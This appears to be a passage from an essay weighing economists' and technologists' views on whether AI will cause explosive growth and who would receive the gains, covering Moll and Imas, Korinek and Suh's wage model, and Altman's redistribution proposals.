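Technologists reply that the ceiling in these models rises as AI becomes able to do more of the work. In the two-input example, output can't pass 2 because half of the economy is out of AI's reach. If AI could do all but a tenth of the work, the ceiling would be 10. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* calculates that if the share of tasks AI can't do halves every six months, AI goes from half of an industry's tasks to 97 percent in two years. The essay calls this extremely aggressive, since it ignores how long firms take to adopt anything. But if AI took over only 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year, the essay's calculations would still allow transformative growth within two decades. Jones and Tonetti measured a historical rate of just under 2 percent.

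Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who heard Jones speak, expects general-purpose robots to do typical human labour about as well as people by around 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Some bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but most would no longer involve human labour. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to how Jones and Tonetti's model treats research. The model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines across all tasks, whereas companies have the most to gain from working on the bottlenecks. Coey also thinks the model should include digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

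The boldest version of the reply is that one breakthrough would be enough, because once AI can do AI research, millions of automated researchers would solve the remaining obstacles, including robotics. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) quote this claim and study whether it holds in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*

Coey's point about research is good, and Jones and Tonetti's historical data can't settle it. The case for robots is weaker. AI's mathematical proofs in 2026 are evidence that it can do research, but not that anyone can build hundreds of millions of reliable robots by 2030. People would first have to build many of the necessary factories, mines and power lines.

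More argument may do little to resolve the disagreement. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2100. The median AI expert initially put the chance at 25 percent and the median superforecaster at 5 percent. The organisers rewarded participants for understanding the other side, but the experts' median stayed at 25 percent and the superforecasters' fell to 2.5 percent. In a follow-up, 22 people each spent 20 to 80 hours on one another's arguments, and their forecasts did not converge either.

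### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In September 2026, the economists Moll and Imas asked *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and answered "Probably not". They name the people whose predictions they doubt: Amodei, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, and Elon Musk, who endorsed Douglas's post advising people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Altman is not among them. Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think an explosion in capabilities has already begun.

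They suggest asking how much richer people will be in 15 years before working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year. One that grows tenfold in that time grows by 16.6 percent a year, and after 30 years it is a hundred times its original size. At today's rate of about 2 percent, people would be about 35 percent richer after 15 years.

Moll and Imas accept that explosive growth is possible in theory. In an ordinary textbook model, adding machines brings diminishing returns because there are only so many workers to use them. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, that limit disappears. But they argue that double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would need five things to hold at once:

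1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make. If they turn instead to personal services, or to goods that need scarce materials, the parts of the economy that machines can't run will hold growth back.
3. Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
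5. AI automates research, and technology itself improves explosively.

If each of the five had a 70 percent chance of holding, independently of the others, all five would hold only about 17 percent of the time. But they are not independent. For example, automated research would make fast automation more likely, so multiplying the odds probably understates the chance of explosive growth.

Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a much more reasonable baseline, though they stress the uncertainty and say they are not making a forecast. That pace is still about twice the usual rate and would fit most of what Altman has written about prosperity.

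Moll has also bet money against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho lose if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Measuring from the previous peak means that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Moll and Ho staked $240,000, of which $40,000 is Moll's, against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. Imas is not part of the bet. At these odds, the bet favours Moll's side if the chance of such growth is below 20 percent. Moll would win even if the economy grew by 10 percent every year, so the bet tests a stronger claim than the one in his essay's title.

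### What would the extra output be for?

Most of these models estimate how much AI would let the economy produce. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy on 3 December 2026, the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle asks what people would want the higher productivity for. Her essay responds to scenarios from Anthropic in which growth ranges from 2.4 to 15.4 percent a year. It does not mention Altman.

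Coyle argues that growth comes from meeting unmet needs, and that a solved problem soon stops driving it. A monk in 1450 took about two years to copy and decorate one manuscript. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were making millions of books a year, and the monk could easily have concluded that printing would drive the economy from then on. Printing is now 0.5 percent of UK GDP, and electricity generation about 2 percent. The modern economy could not exist without both, but they no longer add much to its growth.

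The shrinking share of income in the first table is a small version of the same effect. Something that takes a small share of income can still bring a large benefit. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the work needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second, which made people much better off. Coyle's argument therefore does not undermine Altman's case for abundance, but it is another reason to doubt his case for endless investment. She expects value to shift towards trust, human relationships and handmade things.

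### Why electricity took 40 years

Even a technology that everyone wants can take decades to change an economy. A *diffusion lag* is the delay between a technology becoming available and firms reorganising enough to profit from it. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power in the US economy until 1920. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear.

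Much of that delay came from the need to redesign factories. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one engine, through shafts and belts. At first many owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That usually meant a new building, and few owners would tear down a factory that still made money.

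Jones adds that electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived without changing the long-run growth rate of US income per person, which has averaged about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article, points out that those inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

AI should spread faster than electricity did, because offices already have the computers and connections it needs. But giving staff a chatbot without changing how the firm works is like putting one big electric motor in a factory without reorganizing it. Carollo and colleagues found in 2026 that AI use was growing rapidly, but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all.

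### What Altman has conceded

Altman has moved partly towards this view. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney by video that he had expected AI to eliminate far more white-collar jobs by then. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he said, as reported by Small (2026) in *Sam Altman Warned AI Could Lead to a ‘Jobs Apocalypse’*.

In August he went further, telling the podcaster David Senra that he had expected disruption soon after GPT-4 in 2023, but that "the economy just has so much inertia", since people keep buying from the same companies and using their tools the same way. He thought this would make the change smoother, but said "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* gives the fullest version of the remark. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, he did not say how far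 off the timelines were or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought wrong.

These admissions weaken his claims about speed, especially the suggestion in *Reflections* that AI agents might materially change what companies produce in 2025. They do not affect his claim about costs, because AI can get ten times cheaper whether or not firms use it well. Nor do they undermine his prediction of eventual prosperity, which he did not withdraw.

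The third observation is more complicated because inertia delays investors' returns without limiting how valuable intelligence could become. At a 10 percent cost of capital, a payoff that arrives in ten years is worth 38 percent less today than the same payoff in five. A long enough delay would give investors a reason to slow down even if Altman is right about the eventual value.

Altman and the economists also explain the delay differently. Altman called it "mostly a product failure" and said that AI had all the technological pieces but had not yet had its "iPhone moment". If he is right, one very good product could end much of the delay within a few years. In Jones and Tonetti's model, no single product could do that, because growth accelerates only as machines take over the remaining tasks, and many of those don't depend on how people use computers.

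## Who would receive the gains

Altman does not claim that the gains from AI will be shared fairly. In *Three Observations* he wrote that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up" and might need early intervention. In March 2026 he said that capitalism has depended on something of a balance between the two, Fortune reported. He has proposed several remedies, but he also thinks very cheap AI might spread much of the gains without them.

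### What Altman has proposed

The oldest and most detailed plan is in Altman's March 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything* (Altman, 2021). He warned that most people would end up worse off unless public policy adapted, and he proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain valuation would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute both to every adult citizen.

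Altman estimated the payment at about $13,500 per adult after ten years. US companies were then worth about $50 trillion and private land about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade and that the tax would reduce their value by 15 percent, which leaves $136 trillion. A 2.5 percent tax on that raises $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to his estimate. But Altman suggested phasing the tax in and charging the full rate only once GDP had grown by 50 percent. That would take about 16 years at 2.5 percent growth a year, the median economist's forecast in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The economy would have to grow by more than 4 percent a year for the full payment to arrive within ten years.

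In 2025 Altman floated a "compute budget", an allowance of computing power that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI. He also suggested that "just relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" could have the desired effect.

OpenAI returned to taxes and ownership in a policy paper in April 2026. The paper proposed taxes on automated labour and trials of a 32-hour week, according to The Next Web (2026), and higher capital gains taxes for top earners, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) reported that it also proposed a national wealth fund, partly funded by AI companies, that would invest across the AI economy and send the returns to citizens. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presents the ideas as a starting point for discussion.

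Altman compared the proposals to the New Deal. Goldman (2026) collected less favorable reactions in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, though she thought the paper deserved to be taken seriously. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment said reforms this large require a lot of political work, and called the paper "cover for regulatory nihilism". He wanted the AI industry to spend its lobbying money on promoting the ideas.

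By July, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) noted in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* that this raises questions about conflicts of interest, because the government would profit from a company it regulates. The stake is also small compared with the 2021 plan for an American Equity Fund, which would give the public a stake of that size in every large company about every two years. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, 5 percent would come to a one-time $200 per American adult.

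### Would cheap AI spread the gains by itself?

Competition can achieve much of what Altman hopes for by passing the savings from AI on to buyers. Suppose AI can write a letter for $1 in the town where lawyers charge $100. If many companies offer the service, they undercut each other until the price is close to $1, and buyers keep nearly all of the $99 difference as consumer surplus. If only one company can offer it, at the same $1 cost, that company only has to undercut the lawyers. It might charge $90, in which case buyers save $10 a letter and the company makes $89.

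For older AI, the market looks more like the first case because open models soon catch up, but the newest models come from far fewer companies. Mark Sullivan directed this objection at Altman by name in 2024, in Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman’s vision for a ‘shared prosperity’ from AI*. He noted that OpenAI keeps its best models closed, and he expected AI companies, chip makers and large employers to benefit long before everyone else.

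Competition between AI companies also helps buyers less if the companies all need the same scarce input. When chips or electricity run short, the companies bid up the price, and part of the saving goes to suppliers. Chip shortages should be temporary because manufacturers can build more factories, although that may take a long time. The supply of land, however, is fixed, which is why Altman wanted to tax it.

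Even if prices fall, people need an income to benefit. A worker who earns $4,000 a month might spend $1,500 on rent and $2,500 on everything else. If AI halves the price of everything except housing, her old way of life costs $2,750, and she is better off as long as her pay falls by less than 31 percent. If her rent also rises by half, she can lose only 12.5 percent of her pay before she is worse off. Cheap AI will therefore spread the gains widely if wages hold up, and Altman's argument depends on whether they do.

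### How wages can fall while output soars

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model in which growth reaches 18 percent a year and wages collapse. It mentions Altman only in a footnote, as one of several industry leaders who think human-level AI may come soon.

The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. People can do any task, but machines can do only those below a limit that rises as computers improve. As in the bottleneck models, the economy needs every task.

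In one of the paper's examples, the number of machines is fixed, and together they can do ten times as much work as all the people. The table follows from the paper's equations and sets output and wages at 1 before any automation. The *labour share* is the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
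| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | Almost 100% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

At first automation is very good for workers. Machines are plentiful, so the tasks that still need people are the bottleneck, and employers pay well for them. But as automation spreads, more people compete for each remaining task. Once about 91 percent of tasks are automated, there are more workers than the remaining tasks need. Some have to take work that a machine could do, and no employer will pay them more than the machine costs. Since anyone can do any job in this model, everyone's wage falls to that level.

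The wage falls 85 percent from its peak, and most of the fall comes as machines go from doing 85 percent of tasks to 90 percent. At 80 percent automation, wages would still be growing strongly, with no sign of the coming fall. The economists in the previous section who think bottlenecks will protect workers are right about the early part of this table but possibly wrong about the end.

Korinek and Suh then let people save and build more machines. In their baseline case, machines take over all tasks within 20 years. Wages rise slightly at first and collapse before automation is complete. With the paper's starting values, they end up about 64 percent lower than they began. Wages are measured in goods, so the fall already accounts for everything that machines have made cheaper. If the model is right, people who live on wages alone would be able to buy less than before.

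The long-run growth rate comes from a short formula:

growth = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) / 2 = 18 percent

A is what a unit of capital produces in a year, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the rate at which machines wear out, and η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to saving for later. So the 18 percent depends heavily on the assumption that a dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year. If it produced 30 cents, growth would be 8 percent. The collapse in wages doesn't depend on that number, but it does depend on others:

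- **Machines can eventually do everything.** If some tasks always remain and automation is slow enough, wages can rise forever. In another scenario, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they start to recover after about nine years as people build enough machines to make labour scarce again.
- **People don't insist on humans.** Society might reserve some jobs, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these would keep wages growing.
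- **Technology otherwise stands still.** If AI also automates research, wages can grow again.
- **Nothing else is scarce.** When Korinek and Suh add a fixed supply of minerals, wages peak after about ten years even at the historical pace of automation, and growth eventually stops.

The point about research is Altman's best reply, given how much he expects from faster science. But undoing a 64 percent fall in wages would require technology to become 2.8 times as productive, which would take about 21 years at 5 percent growth a year.

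### Who owns the machines

Korinek and Suh model an economy in which a single household does all the work and owns all the machines. The household loses its wages but still gets much richer. In a real economy, many people own very little, and how they fared would depend on whether they had acquired any capital before their wages fell.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel think the gap would keep widening. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra hammers are worth little without extra hands to use them, so accumulating capital also raised wages. Full automation would remove that check. A family with no savings would earn no return, while one that earned 4 percent a year on its savings would multiply them sevenfold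 in 50 years, and one that earned 7 percent would multiply them about 29-fold.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) describes an argument that labour's share of income will go to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht complains that it is easy to lose track of the argument's separate parts, such as how easily machines replace workers and who ends up paying a tax. The distinction between labour's share and wages is especially important for judging Altman's claims. Wages can rise while the labour share falls towards zero, as long as capital income rises faster, and society would then be very unequal but not poor.

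Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast a milder outcome. The richest tenth of Americans owned 71.2 percent of the country's wealth in 2025, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). If AI progress is rapid, which the economists thought unlikely, their median forecast is that this share will rise to 75 percent in 2030 and 80 percent in 2050. The share was last that high in 1939.

A larger share for the rich doesn't have to make everyone else poorer. If total wealth grew by 3.5 percent a year until 2050, in line with the economists' growth forecast for the rapid case, the richest tenth would have about 2.7 times as much as in 2025, and everyone else together would have about 1.6 times as much. These figures ignore population growth. Altman's prediction of prosperity and his worry about capital and labour would then both have come true.

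Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, worries more about power than about living standards. In a June 2026 commentary that ran in The Manila Times, he praised Altman's writing on general AI as unusually insightful about the risks, and agreed that the private sector can't handle them alone. But he thinks a universal basic income, which he says Altman has advocated, may not be enough, because a few billionaires who control AI could threaten democracy even if nobody is poor. He proposes a "universal basic share", a limit on how much of the world's wealth any person or small group may hold.

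Basu's proposed limit conflicts with Altman's 2021 promise of "a floor for everyone in exchange for a ceiling for no one". Basu doesn't say where the limit should be or who would enforce it across borders. Still, an annual payment does little about the danger Basu describes, because a person can receive $13,500 a year and have no say over how anyone uses AI.

Economists are not keen on basic income either, though mostly for other reasons. In the survey, 37 percent supported it and 38 percent opposed it, and they expected it to reduce the share of adults working or looking for work by two percentage points. About 46 percent opposed a tax on computing power. Job retraining had the most support, at 72 percent. Retraining makes sense if AI leaves plenty of work for people to move into, but it would achieve nothing in the case shown in the last row of Korinek and Suh's table.

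### Steering AI, or leaving it alone

Most of Altman's proposals would share out the gains after companies have made them. Acemoglu and his fellow Nobel laureate Simon Johnson want to intervene earlier, by changing the technology and the bargaining. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024) summarises their argument, which addresses the AI industry and does not name Altman.

Acemoglu argues that companies use AI too much to replace workers and too little to give them better information. The worst cases are what he calls "so-so technology", which does a job no better, or barely better, than a person but costs the employer less. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $20 an hour and software does the same work for $19. The economy gains $1 an hour, while the worker loses $20 an hour until she finds another job. A tool that helped her solve harder problems could raise both the firm's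 output and her pay.

Acemoglu and Johnson also argue that higher productivity raises wages only when workers can push for a share of the gains. They say this took decades of struggle in 19th-century England. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, first argued that machinery would benefit society but later concluded that it could harm workers if it only replaced them.

Strikes would help workers more in the future Acemoglu expects than in the one Altman expects. A strike works because the employer can't easily replace the strikers, and most workers would still be hard to replace if AI could profitably do about 5 percent of tasks, as Acemoglu expects. If AI could do nearly all tasks, as Altman expects, workers would lose that leverage and have to rely on their votes and on what they own.

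Acemoglu signed a statement that economists published on 13 July 2026. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek was one of its four organisers, and more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. They call for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it so that it complements people. The statement does not mention Altman.

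The statement has impressive signatories but is weak evidence for any particular forecast. It says only that such a transformation *could* happen, so Acemoglu could sign it despite his low forecast. It also proposes no specific policy. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* attributes the broad agreement to this vagueness. It quotes the economist John Cochrane, who was glad that nobody had tried to steer the development of the steam engine and objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing".

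Christopher Koopman, who runs the pro-growth Abundance Institute, directed a similar objection at Altman himself. In September 2026, Altman told the United Nations that AI could bring either a new Renaissance or the "upheaval and disarray" of a new Industrial Revolution, and called for international cooperation and standards. In *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, Koopman (2026) replied that Altman had the two periods the wrong way round. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, whereas the Industrial Revolution began the greatest improvement in living conditions ever. Koopman argued that the rules Altman favours would "cement the power of existing companies", including OpenAI.

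That could happen if complying with the rules costs every company about the same. A bill of $50 million a year would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $50 billion in sales, but half of revenue at a start-up with $100 million. Fewer start-ups would mean less competition, and therefore less of the price-cutting that Altman counts on to spread the gains. But Koopman doesn't discuss a specific rule, and governments could exempt small companies. His objection also applies little to the American Equity Fund, which would tax only companies above a certain size.

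Koopman's history is compatible with Acemoglu and Johnson's. He compares child mortality around 1800, when one in three English children died before the age of five, with today's rate of about one in 200. They write about the decades in between, when machines were making the country richer but many workers had not yet benefited much.
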